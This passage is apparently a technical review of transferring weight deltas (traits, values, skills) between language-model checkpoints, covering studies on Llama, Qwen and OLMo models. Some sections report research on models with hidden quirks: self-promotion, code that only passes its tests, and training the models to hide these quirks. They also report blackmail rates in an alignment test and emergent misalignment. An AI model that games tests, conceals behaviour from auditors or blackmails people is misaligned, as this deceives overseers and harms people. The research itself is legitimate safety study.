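Sun and colleagues learned all ten trait deltas on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, and added them to that model's descendants. A developer could instead learn a delta on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and add it to the Instruct version. No published study appears to have tried this with a Big Five trait, but researchers have run direct tests with values and odd habits, and in most of them a good part of the behaviour carries over.

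Beethoven and the Korean model are each one fairly narrow fine-tune away from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But a delta learned on the pretrained model has to work on a model that has since gone through all of post-training, which deliberately shapes the model's behavior and may work against the trait. If the delta still works, a developer could learn it once and add it to every later post-trained release.

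The sum can be written in two ways:

θ(instruct) + δ = [θ(pretrained) + δ] + [θ(instruct) − θ(pretrained)]

The right-hand side is a pretrained model trained to have the trait, plus the chat delta that Huang and colleagues used. Their Chinese models therefore have the same arrangement, with a language in place of a trait. Lowet and Kurzeja's constitutional adapters are another example, because they also came from pretrained models.

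Developers also transfer skills this way. *GIFT* (2026) describes an earlier method, Shadow-FT, which learns an update on the pretrained model and moves it to the instruct version because tuning the instruct model directly is unstable. *GIFT* also weights each token during training according to the instruct model's confidence in it, so that the adapter fits the instruct model better after the merge. Other teams have moved the instruction-tuning delta itself between versions of Llama.

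### Quirks learned on the pretrained model

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, came closest to testing this for traits. They took four quirks from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. The quirks were concern for animal welfare, optimism in certain contexts, self-promotion, and writing code that only passes the tests. For each quirk, they trained a LoRA adapter on the pretrained model, using invented documents, such as news articles and company communications, that describe a model behaving that way. They then added the adapter to the post-trained model at a coefficient of 1. For comparison, they trained a second adapter directly on the post-trained model.

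A judge model then answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply to 200 requests designed to bring out the quirk. The table gives the average over the four quirks, out of 100. It also shows how consistently the model prefers one thing to another across 500 items, where random choices would score 0.

| Model | Measure | Unmodified | Trained directly | Delta from pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
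| Qwen3-14B | Quirk score | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Consistency of preferences | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Quirk score | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Consistency of preferences | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |

On Qwen, the transferred delta produced 80% of the change that direct training did. On Llama it produced only 32%. (These are not retained effects, since the comparison is with training the recipient itself and not with the change on the source checkpoint.)

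The Llama shortfall fell from 32.1 points to 2.1 after a second round of training on conversations. That round was meant to teach the models to hide their quirks, but some of the conversations also displayed them, which Nutter and colleagues think may explain the recovery. Either the delta had left a disposition that rarely showed, or the conversations taught the quirk again.

Direct training damaged the rest of the model much more than transferring the delta did. It disrupted preferences and led models to treat invented things as real. Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before any training, 53% after direct training and 18% with the transferred delta.

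Some of this advantage could come from the transferred delta having a weaker effect overall, and Nutter and colleagues note that stronger expression of a trait often goes with more damage. A separate experiment with five false facts suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They stopped direct training early, when it had instilled the false beliefs about as strongly as the transferred delta had (84 out of 100, against 82 for the delta). Preference consistency was 33.1 with direct training and 60.1 with the delta.

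They also tested whether one delta works at every stage of post-training, using OLMo-3-32B, for which the Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. An animal-welfare adapter learned before any of these stages still worked after all of them. It scored 42.4 on the final version without extended reasoning, compared with 57.0 for an adapter trained on that version, and 51.0 on the final reasoning version, compared with 55.1. The early adapter's main benefit was that it did not reduce preference consistency on the final non-reasoning model, whereas adapters learned after supervised fine-tuning or DPO reduced it by at least 17 points.

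### Adding a value later, or training it in first

A developer can also train a trait into the pretrained model and then run post-training on top, which can weaken or erase the trait. This doesn't happen with a saved delta, because the developer adds it after post-training.

Nutter and colleagues compared the two on a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Cho and colleagues had trained on documents about a constitution. The delta was the difference in weights between this model and a control trained only on ordinary text, both before instruction tuning. They tested for the trait with a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone.

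| Blackmail rate | Before instruction tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 37% | 45% |
| Constitution trained in first | 0% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| Constitution delta added afterwards | not applicable | 1.2% | 0.2% |

Post-training undid most of the benefit of earlier training on the constitution. Adding the same weight delta after post-training almost eliminated blackmail. The blackmail scenario probably overstates the advantage of adding the delta last, because the gap was much smaller on a set of other alignment tests, where the three models scored 93, 94 and 98 out of 100 after supervised fine-tuning. Adding the delta also lowered preference consistency from 62 to 54.

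A smaller experiment on Qwen3-14B supports the same conclusion. After Nutter's team ran their own post-training with 200,000 examples, the control scored 29 on animal welfare, the model that had learned the value first scored 46, and the control with the value's delta added afterwards scored 72.

This is useful for anyone who wants to give a finished model a trait, but less so for a developer who wants to use the delta to predict the effect of adding pretraining data, because the delta overstates how much of the trait would remain when the model is released.

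### Traits learned from conversations

All the deltas so far came from documents. The personality deltas come from Big5-Chat, which consists of dialogues, and the one result on dialogue data is less encouraging.

Nutter and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of harmful advice starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on conversations containing either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. When they trained the post-trained model directly, about 15% and 17% of its answers to eight harmless questions were misaligned. When they instead trained the pretrained model and added the weight delta to the post-trained model with a coefficient of 1, the rates were 0.13% and 0%.

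The behaviour appeared at higher coefficients, at a rate of 15.8% with the medical delta at 3 and 12.2% with the financial delta at 2.5. The answers stayed coherent at these coefficients, whereas the directly trained medical model was already losing coherence at 1.25. The transferred financial adapter was slightly larger than the directly trained one, and tripling its training made no difference at a coefficient of 1, so too little training doesn't explain the result.

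A Big Five delta learned on Llama-3.1-8B from Big5-Chat might therefore have very little effect at a coefficient of 1.4, which Sun and colleagues used. But emergent misalignment is a harder test than theirs because it is a side effect of the training rather than the trained behavior. The eight questions also don't measure whether the bad advice itself carried over at a coefficient of 1. Only answers that a judge rates below 30 out of 100 for alignment count as misaligned, so a moderate shift in every answer could register as zero. A more direct test would be to repeat the ten personality fine-tunes on the pretrained Llama, add the deltas to the Instruct version, and run the interview at coefficients from 0.5 to 3.

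### Was the trait already there?

Sun and colleagues think a delta mostly amplifies traits the model already represents, which could explain why a change learned on one model can work on another that has since been through much more training.

In their comparison of hidden states, the trait models moved steadily further from the unmodified checkpoint in deeper layers, with larger and more varied drops in similarity after layer 16. When a prompt gave the checkpoint the same trait, the two sets of hidden states stayed similar at every depth.

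This would be more convincing with a comparison to a checkpoint prompted to be shy. If the high-extraversion model is just as similar to that checkpoint, the similarity has nothing to do with extraversion. The checkpoint had also already been through post-training, so the similarity can't show whether the representations come from pretraining or from Meta's post-training.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied this question by looking for activation directions in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They looked for four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. A pretrained model doesn't follow instructions, so they gave it a description of a malicious or kind character called Alex and had it continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet".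 The direction for evil is the average activation while writing the malicious continuations minus the average while writing the kind ones.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining (roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens). They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. Humour was the exception and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Random directions of the same length and directions built from the same text with shuffled labels had almost no effect on the trait scores.

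Directions from these early checkpoints still steered the final instruct model, though later ones generally steered it more strongly. The earliest direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the one from the end of pretraining. That is still far above chance, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity near 0. Such different directions both steered the model, which suggests that a trait has no single correct direction. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted "evil" from descriptions, dialogues and stories, the three directions had similarities below 0.5 to one another. Each one made the model more evil in the other formats, although the dialogue direction's effect on stories was not statistically significant.

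Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only impoliteness, perhaps because its example answers are polite. Evil and sycophancy fell at the DPO stage, when the model first learned from preferences between answers. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little.

The results broadly held on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. The directions were already present in its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Post-training suppressed the traits less than in OLMo-3, except for evil. Evil directions taken before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens hardly steered the instruct model.

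The team re-tuned the steering strength for the instruct models, which complicates the comparison. For Apertus, they raised it from 0.2 to 0.5 of the typical activation length for sycophancy and from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness. The Apertus directions therefore still worked after post-training, but at between two and five times the original strength. Nutter's team had to strengthen their conversational deltas by a similar factor.

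### The same persona in two post-trained models

Another way to see what post-training does to personality is to give models the same persona in a prompt and compare how much their answers change. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, did this with 57 attributes, such as risk tolerance, empathy and religious belief, on seven pairs of pretrained and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each question has two options, A and B, and an attribute's effect is the change in the log odds of choosing A when the persona changes on that attribute, for instance from cautious to bold.

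They then measured how well one post-trained model's effects predict another's on new questions, after multiplying all of the first model's effects by one fitted number. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than predicting that the persona has no effect. The median score across 42 pairings was 0.47. Scaling up a model's own effects from before post-training scored 0.62 to 0.79, so a model's pretrained version usually predicted its behaviour better than another company's post-trained model did.

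The exception was a pair of models post-trained from the same base, Llama-3.1-8B. These were the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tülu's effects predicted those of Meta's model with a score of 0.70, better than the 0.64 from the pretrained Llama. Zhou and colleagues found no such advantage when predicting Tülu's effects from those of Meta's model. The score is about the same in that direction, because with a single fitted multiplier it is roughly the squared correlation between the two sets of effects. But the pretrained Llama predicts Tülu's effects better than it predicts those of Meta's model, with a score of about 0.72.

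Shared ancestry helps, but models post-trained with two different recipes still react differently to the same persona. Training also doesn't change the effects of all attributes in the same direction. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three question types.

DPO acted more evenly than supervised fine-tuning. A single multiplier removed about 70% to 80% of the error in predicting DPO's effects, but only 3% to 37% for supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo-3-7B, DPO made responses to ordinary personas 1.8 times as large. Moskvoretskii's team saw DPO weaken evil and sycophancy in the same model, so DPO seems to weaken harmful traits specifically, not personas in general. If weight deltas behave the same way, a high-extraversion delta from the pretrained model might pass through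 DPO intact while a low-agreeableness delta lost much of its effect, and the two would need different coefficients.

### From activations to weights

Steering does not test how a weight delta's effect changes when a layer receives different activations. If a layer in the source checkpoint receives activations x, a weight delta δ changes its output by δx. In the recipient, the same layer receives different activations x′, so the change becomes δx′. Steering adds the same activation direction r in both models, whatever the layer receives.

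Steering therefore tests whether the recipient's later layers still respond to a direction. A weight delta depends on that response too, but it also needs the recipient to supply inputs similar to those it was trained on. That could be why the conversational deltas had no effect at a coefficient of 1. A pretrained model has had little or no training on the chat template, so its activations during a conversation may differ substantially from the instruct model's. If the adapter responds less strongly to the instruct model's activations, a larger coefficient would compensate. Nutter and colleagues also attribute the failure to a mismatch between the weights used in training and those used afterwards, but they didn't measure the activations. Running the same conversations through both models and comparing the sizes of δx and δx′ would test this explanation.

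A delta might still work on Apertus even though the directions for evil stopped working there. Those directions acted on one layer, while a delta usually changes many and could produce the trait in another way. Persona prompts are even less relevant to deltas, because they show how a model reacts to a description of a person and involve no learned change that could be transferred.

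## How far can two checkpoints drift apart before a delta stops working?

No one has found a distance between two checkpoints beyond which a delta reliably stops working. In the most useful experiment so far, a mathematics delta worked fully on a checkpoint 6,000 training steps later than the one it came from, but not at all on a checkpoint 6,000 steps earlier. This suggests that what a model learns between checkpoints matters more than the number of steps.

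### How two deltas interact

Write f(θ) for one number that a model with weights θ outputs for a fixed prompt, such as the score it gives to "party" as the next word. Let θ be the ancestor's weights, D the recipient's descendant delta and δ the trait delta. Two more symbols describe how f responds when the weights change:

- g is the gradient, a list with one slope per weight. Each slope is how fast f changes as that weight changes.
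- H is the Hessian, a table with one entry per pair of weights. Each entry is how much the slope for one weight changes when the other weight changes.

If both deltas are fairly small, the edited model's output is approximately

f(θ + D + δ) ≈ f(θ) + g·D + g·δ + ½ DᵀHD + ½ δᵀHδ + DᵀHδ

The terms g·D and g·δ are the first-order effects of the two deltas. The terms with ½ are corrections that each delta would cause on its own. Only the last term, DᵀHδ, couples the two deltas.

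On the source checkpoint, where D is zero, the trait delta changes the output by E = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ. On the recipient it changes the output by E + DᵀHδ. For this one output, then,

retained effect ≈ 1 + DᵀHδ / E

Transfer works while the coupling is small compared with E. Doubling D doubles the coupling but does not change E, so the delta's effect becomes less predictable as the recipient drifts. Increasing the trait delta's coefficient strengthens the trait but hardly changes the retained share, because E and the coupling increase together. The 0.6 in Sun and colleagues' formula does change that share, because it makes the coupling 40% smaller than it would be on an intact recipient.

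A made-up network with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. Its input is always 1, and it multiplies the input by a and then by b, so its output is f = a · b. The ancestor has a = 1 and b = 1. The trait delta adds 0.10 to a, and the recipient's fine-tuning has changed only b.

| Change in b | Output before the trait delta | Output after | Effect of the trait delta | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
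| 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | +0.10 | 100% |
| −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.08 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 50% |
| −1.2 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.02 | −20% |

The two deltas change different weights, but they interact because b multiplies the output of a. Here E is 0.10, and the coupling is 0.10 times the change in b. If fine-tuning had raised b, the retained effect would have been above 100%. If the network added its weights instead of multiplying them, H would be zero, and no amount of drift would matter.

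A language model has billions of such pairs, and their contributions can be positive or negative. If D and δ are unrelated, most of the contributions should cancel. The expansion also stops at second order, so it becomes unreliable once D is large.

Some researchers try to remove the coupling during training. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with its first-order approximation, f(θ) + g·(change in weights), which has no second derivatives and therefore no coupling. A delta can still disturb another task, because g·δ may be large on that task's prompts, so the paper adds a penalty that keeps it small.

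Their goal is weight disentanglement, a property that Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard introduced in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) defines it as the requirement that each delta affect only prompts from its own task. That is the wrong goal for a trait delta, which should affect a Korean conversation or a question about a scan report as much as any other prompt. A trait delta needs a small coupling and a large g·δ on the recipient's own prompts.

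The 2023 paper reports that in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, two deltas interacted very little near the ancestor's weights but much more once both coefficients went above 1.

### Measuring the coupling

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) directly measured the interaction between two deltas in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*. They ran the ancestor alone, with each delta separately, and with both. If the deltas didn't interact, each next-token score with both deltas would equal the sum of the two single-delta scores minus the ancestor's score. They compared the actual next-token probabilities with both deltas to this prediction, then divided the discrepancy by the total shift from the ancestor.

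On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with code prompts and deltas rescaled to the same length, the ratio was about 0.4% for a code delta and a random direction. It was 2.5% for code and maths, 8.5% for code and safety, and 9.3% for two code deltas from separate training runs. These percentages understate the coupling because the measure of discrepancy grows roughly with the square of a small difference, so 8.5% could mean a coupling of nearly 30% of the shift in scores.

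The ratio seems to be higher when the two deltas are more closely related, although the last pair also moves the model twice as far in one direction, which could raise the ratio too. If traits follow the same pattern, a high-extraversion delta should interact more with Beethoven's training, which also shaped how the model talks about itself, than with training on mathematics.

The interaction also depends on the prompt. On plain code prompts from public tests, the code and safety deltas interacted 6.9 percentage points more than the code and maths deltas. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction layout from the deltas' training data, the difference fell to 0.3 points. In a chat template that was not in the training data, it was 12.5 points. According to a companion study, the difference fell in the training layout because the deltas have a much larger effect there,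 so the interaction is a smaller share of that effect.

That is encouraging for a trait delta used in the chat template it was trained on. But a personality interview in that template could miss interactions that appear when the recipient model uses a different template.

### Linear mode connectivity

Researchers often explain successful transfer by linear mode connectivity, the property that every model on the straight line between two checkpoints performs about as well as the two ends. The models on the line between checkpoints A and B are

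θ(μ) = (1 − μ) · θ(A) + μ · θ(B), with μ from 0 to 1

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, tested this with RoBERTa, an early language model. They trained it further on biomedical papers, fine-tuned the old and new versions on the same biomedical classification task, and evaluated 25 models along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Performance dipped only slightly in the middle. When they replaced the new version with a RoBERTa pretrained from scratch, performance in the middle dropped sharply. Independently trained networks can have their hidden units in different orders, so interpolating between their weights may mix unrelated units.

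A trait transfer doesn't take place on such a line. If A is the recipient and B is the trait model, the line consists of the models

θ(ancestor) + (1 − μ) · D + μ · δ

The midpoint of the line between the two checkpoints has half of each delta. Adding both deltas in full puts the edited model twice as far from the ancestor in the same direction. The formula with weights 0.6 and 1.4 also puts it twice as far out as the line's point at μ = 0.7. So a model with both deltas at full strength can fail even when the models along the line work well.

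Connectivity also concerns performance on a chosen test. Models along the line from a reserved model to an outgoing one could all have the same MMLU score while extraversion rises steadily. Connectivity is a useful sign that two checkpoints are compatible, but the coupling is a better guide to whether a particular delta will work.

Qin and colleagues tested transfer directly. They fine-tuned the original RoBERTa on a task and added the weight change to later checkpoints without any more training. The benefit shrank quickly at first and then levelled off, with the later checkpoints still performing much better than they did without the weight change.

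They then trained RoBERTa on four kinds of text in turn: biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news. The old weight change worked best on the last of the four checkpoints, even though that checkpoint had trained the longest. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because news is the most similar to RoBERTa's original training data.

### From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough tests on modern models. They made a chat delta from Llama 3.0 8B, as Huang and colleagues had done with Llama 2, and added it to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with a coefficient of 1. They also added the 3.1 delta to Llama 3.0.

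The table gives scores for the first direction. It also gives retained effects for both directions, calculated from the published scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, MATH consists of competition math problems, and ARC and GPQA are science tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | With the 3.0 delta | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Retained effect | Retained effect, 3.1 delta on 3.0 |
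|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 111% | 95% |
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 91% | 91% |
| MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 92% | 88% |
| ARC | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 137% | 72% |
| GPQA | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 116% | 38% |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 94% | 54% |

The borrowed delta made Llama 3.1 follow instructions slightly better than Meta's own post-training did. On the three tests where post-training changes the score most (IFEval, GSM8K and MATH), the delta kept 88% to 111% of its effect in both directions. The percentages for the other tests are less reliable because post-training changes those scores by less than 11 points, and sometimes by only 2 or 3.

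A delta also carries over the limits of the post-training that produced it. With the 3.0 delta, Llama 3.1 scored only 29.9 on MATH, because the 3.0 post-training had taught less mathematics than the 3.1 post-training. With the 3.1 delta, Llama 3.0 scored 44.7, well above the 28.8 of Meta's own Llama 3.0 Instruct.

Deltas from later stages of post-training also transferred. Tülu 3 scored 81.7 on IFEval after its DPO stage, and Llama 3.0 scored 82.9 with Tülu 3's delta from Llama 3.1 added.

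Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately for Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, using about 15,000 examples for each language, and added each delta to Llama 3.1 Instruct. They tested on Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU.

| Language | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 Instruct | With the 3.0 language delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 30.8 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
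| Malagasy | 23.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 23.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

The delta helped in Turkish and Malagasy but not in Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. The Sinhala delta may have transferred well but had little to add. Random guessing scores 25, so only the Turkish result is far above chance.

These are instruct-to-instruct transfers, like those in the personality study. The language deltas were trained with the same peak learning rate as the ten trait deltas but for 30,000 steps instead of about 470, so they are probably larger. All ten trait deltas could be added to Llama 3.0 Instruct in the same way, but no one appears to have published that test.

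### Five checkpoints of OLMo 2

To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, an Allen Institute model with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps into the main stage, which used general web text. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage, which used better web text and more science and mathematics.

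Each checkpoint was fine-tuned on the same 220,000 maths examples, and each resulting delta was added to the other four checkpoints. The table shows GSM8K scores, with the scores for each checkpoint's own delta in bold.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delta | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Delta from 1 | **45.1** | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
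| Delta from 2 | 19.0 | **50.7** | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Delta from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | **60.4** | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Delta from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | **75.7** | 77.1 |
| Delta from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | **75.5** |

The last checkpoint scores 65.5 without a delta and 77.1 with its neighbour's, which is better than the 75.5 it reaches with its own. With the earliest checkpoint's delta, it drops to 19.6. (One passage in the paper gives this score as 10.6, but the results tables agree on 19.6.)

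The checkpoints form two groups. Deltas transferred among checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 help, but even the best keeps only 49% of its effect. Deltas transfer between checkpoints 4 and 5 with almost no loss. Between the groups, only the delta from checkpoint 3 helps. It adds 4.1 points to checkpoint 4, while the delta from checkpoint 4 takes 1.8 points off checkpoint 3.

Training time can't explain this grouping. Checkpoint 4 is 6,000 steps from both checkpoint 3 and checkpoint 5, but its delta works only on checkpoint 5. The data changed between checkpoints 3 and 4, which fits Qin and colleagues' finding that the kind of text matters more than the amount.

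Distance in weight space can't explain the one-way transfer between checkpoints 3 and 4 either, because the distance is the same in both directions. A likelier reason is that checkpoint 4 had already learned a lot of mathematics before fine-tuning. Its delta probably gets the model to use that knowledge, which checkpoint 3 doesn't have yet.

Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between linearly connected checkpoints, but they infer this from the groups and don't report testing any points on the line between two models. They also conclude that stronger models benefit more from a transferred delta. That may be true, but the two strongest checkpoints are also the only pair from the second stage, so this experiment can't separate the effect of strength from that of compatibility.

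### Fine-tuning after a poor transfer

Further training repairs even the worst of these transfers. Fine-tuning checkpoint 5 with the earliest delta already added raised its GSM8K score from 19.6 to 78.6, higher than the 75.5 from fine-tuning checkpoint 5 alone. In every combination, adding a transferred delta before fine-tuning gave a better score than fine-tuning alone. Training also converged faster.

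The comparison somewhat favours the borrowed delta, because that delta came from training on the same 220,000 examples, so a model that uses it has in effect gone through the data twice.

On three tests outside the training data, the last checkpoint did about as well with checkpoint 4's delta and fine-tuning as with fine-tuning alone. Adding the delta gave slightly better scores on two tests and a slightly worse score on questions about tables (46.4 with the delta, 48.5 without).

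A developer who releases models regularly can add the previous version's delta to each new version, fine-tune it, and save the new delta for the next one. On checkpoint 3, this gave a score of 67.0, compared with 62.7 when the delta came from checkpoint 2 alone. On checkpoints 4 and 5, the two approaches differed by 0.3 points.

The same repair should work for a personality trait, but it requires the original dialogues or similar ones. The repair would then train the recipient on the personality directly, so a high extraversion score would no longer be evidence that the delta had transferred.

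### Would the limit be the same for personality?

There is probably no single limit, because it varies between tests of the same OLMo checkpoints. Lin and colleagues took the full post-training delta of the finished OLMo 2 and added it to checkpoint 3, across the same change of data that made the maths deltas fail. IFEval rose from 15.7 to 68.3, the same 52.6-point gain that the delta gives the finished model. MATH rose only from 5.7 to 10.3, which is 44% of the gain on the finished model.

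The same delta can even have opposite effects on two maths tests. The earliest delta lowered checkpoint 4's GSM8K score from 64.5 to 27.5 but raised its score on MATH500, a sample of the competition problems, from 11.6 to 19.2. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples and the MATH500 prompts included none, so some of the MATH500 gain may come from the delta changing how the model lays out its answers.

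In mathematics, one wrong step usually ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves a five-step problem about 77% of the time, but only 33% of the time if its accuracy per step drops to 80%. A trait score should fall more gradually than math accuracy as the coupling grows, because it averages many separate answers and a slightly less outgoing reply still counts toward it.

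Transferring a trait may also require less of the recipient model than transferring a maths skill, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions for most of the traits they tested very early in pretraining.

Behaviour transfer has a limit too. Lin and colleagues applied the post-training delta to another OLMo 2 checkpoint that scored 25.0 on MMLU, no better than guessing. Its IFEval score rose only from 12.2 to 13.3, and its MMLU score fell to 1.4, which suggests the model could hardly produce a valid answer.

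The weak conversational deltas of Nutter and colleagues are another reason for caution. Traits probably survive more drift than maths skills do, but this is a guess based on other kinds of delta.

### Predicting whether a delta will transfer

The size of the changes is the obvious predictor of whether a delta will still work, but an earlier paper shows that it can easily mislead. In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small task deltas on Mistral-7B and added them to a version that they had trained further on general instructions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the new version scored 87.46 without the delta, 90.24 with it and 90.67 when they retrained it instead. On GSM8K, the old delta beat retraining, 41.32 to 34.95.

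They explain this by noting that the difference between the old delta and the one retraining would give is 79 to 194 times smaller than the model's full weights, which they call negligible. The useful comparison is with the size of the delta itself, because almost any fine-tuning delta is tiny next to the full weights. Their argument would also imply that leaving the delta out altogether makes no difference.

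*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), a paper on distilling post-trained models, compares deltas with each other. It reports a preliminary correlation in which transfer was more reliable when the delta from the base model pointed in a similar direction to the one learned directly on the recipient. This is impractical as a predictor, because getting the second delta requires the training that transfer was supposed to avoid.

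Zhu and colleagues could not use other simple measures of the weights to predict how new pairs of deltas would interact. *PermDoRA* (2026) reports that accounting for adapters' geometry when merging them did not substantially reduce interference.

In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 639 adapters that each taught Llama-3.2-3B the answer to one question it had got wrong. They merged each adapter with random others and checked whether the answer survived. An adapter's size barely correlated with survival (0.10). Answers survived more often when the original model had already come close to getting them right.

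This fits Sun and colleagues' suggestion that their deltas mostly amplify traits the model already represents. But every adapter came from the same checkpoint, so the experiment tested how well deltas still work when combined, not how well they work after checkpoints drift apart.

Rahamim and colleagues also found that the easiest adapters to merge produced the same answers no matter what they were merged with, and concluded that mergeability depends mostly on the delta itself. If so, a trait delta that worked on Beethoven should also work on a Korean model.

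Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They merged 190 pairs of image classifiers with five methods and found that how well a classifier merges depends on both its partner and the method. They also built a predictor from 28 measures taken before merging. Its scores correlated 0.45 to 0.70 with the results on tasks it hadn't seen, so it explained between a fifth and a half of the variation.

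The most informative measure was the distance between the two models' gradients. Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the correlation by about 0.14 on average, while leaving out the size and direction of the deltas lowered it by only about 0.01.

The second-order expansion suggests why gradients do better than distance. Moving from the ancestor to the recipient changes the gradient by approximately HD, and multiplying that change by δ gives the coupling, DᵀHδ. The distance between two checkpoints depends on D but not on H. Zhou and colleagues used gradients of the training loss rather than of an output, so the match is only approximate.

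The same reasoning gives a predictor for traits that no one appears to have tried:

predicted retained effect ≈ (gradient at the recipient · δ) / (gradient at the source checkpoint · δ)

Here f could be how much more likely the model is to give an outgoing answer than a reserved one, averaged over the interview questions. The estimate ignores the ½ δᵀHδ term, so it should work best for small deltas such as those from the personality training. For a single recipient, adding the delta and running the interview is simpler. The estimate would be more useful for someone choosing among hundreds of public fine-tunes, or for finding out how much of the Korean model's weaker result comes from drift.

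## Why does a delta fail on a model of another size or family?

A trait delta is a set of changes to the weights at particular positions in one model. A larger or smaller model has different positions. A separately trained model of the same size has the same positions, but the weights there have different functions, and the model may lack some of the features that the delta acts on.

### The shapes don't match

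Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which passes each token's activations through thousands of hidden units. Meta and Alibaba publish the dimensions of their models:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 28 |
| Width (numbers passed between layers, per token) | 4,096 | 8,192 | 3,584 |
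| Feed-forward units per layer | 14,336 | 28,672 | 18,944 |
| Rows in the vocabulary table | 128,256 | 128,256 | 152,064 |
| Numbers in one feed-forward matrix | 58.7 million | 234.9 million | 67.9 million |

The high-extraversion delta is the trait model's weights minus the source checkpoint's. For one feed-forward matrix, the delta has 14,336 rows of 4,096 numbers, while the corresponding matrix in Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 rows of 3,584. Because the shapes differ, a program that tries to add the delta to Qwen's weights stops with an error.

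Cropping the delta or padding it with zeros could make it fit, but that would pair rows by number alone. It would also pair the wrong layers, since the sixteenth layer is halfway through Llama-3.1-8B but a fifth of the way through Llama-3.1-70B. Even the vocabulary tables of these two models, which list the same tokens in the same order, don't match, because each row is twice as long in the larger model.

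Weight shapes occasionally match across families. Mistral-7B has the same number of layers, width and feed-forward units as Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who left out the embedding and output layers, as Huang and colleagues did for Breeze-7B, could add a Llama trait delta to Mistral without an error. No published study appears to have tried this with a Big Five trait. The delta would probably fail to transfer the trait, because weights in the same position in the two models can have unrelated functions.

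### The same function in a different order

A small network shows why. Network A has one input x and two hidden units with input weights (2, −1) and output weights (1, 3). The units use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0:

A(x) = 1 · ReLU(2x) + 3 · ReLU(−x)

Network B is network A with its units swapped, so B's input weights are (−1, 2) and its output weights are (3, 1). Both networks give the same output for every input. Suppose fine-tuning A produced the delta (1, 0) on the output weights.

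| Network | Output weights | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| A with delta (1, 0) | (2, 3) | 4 | 3 |
| B | (3, 1) | 2 | 3 |
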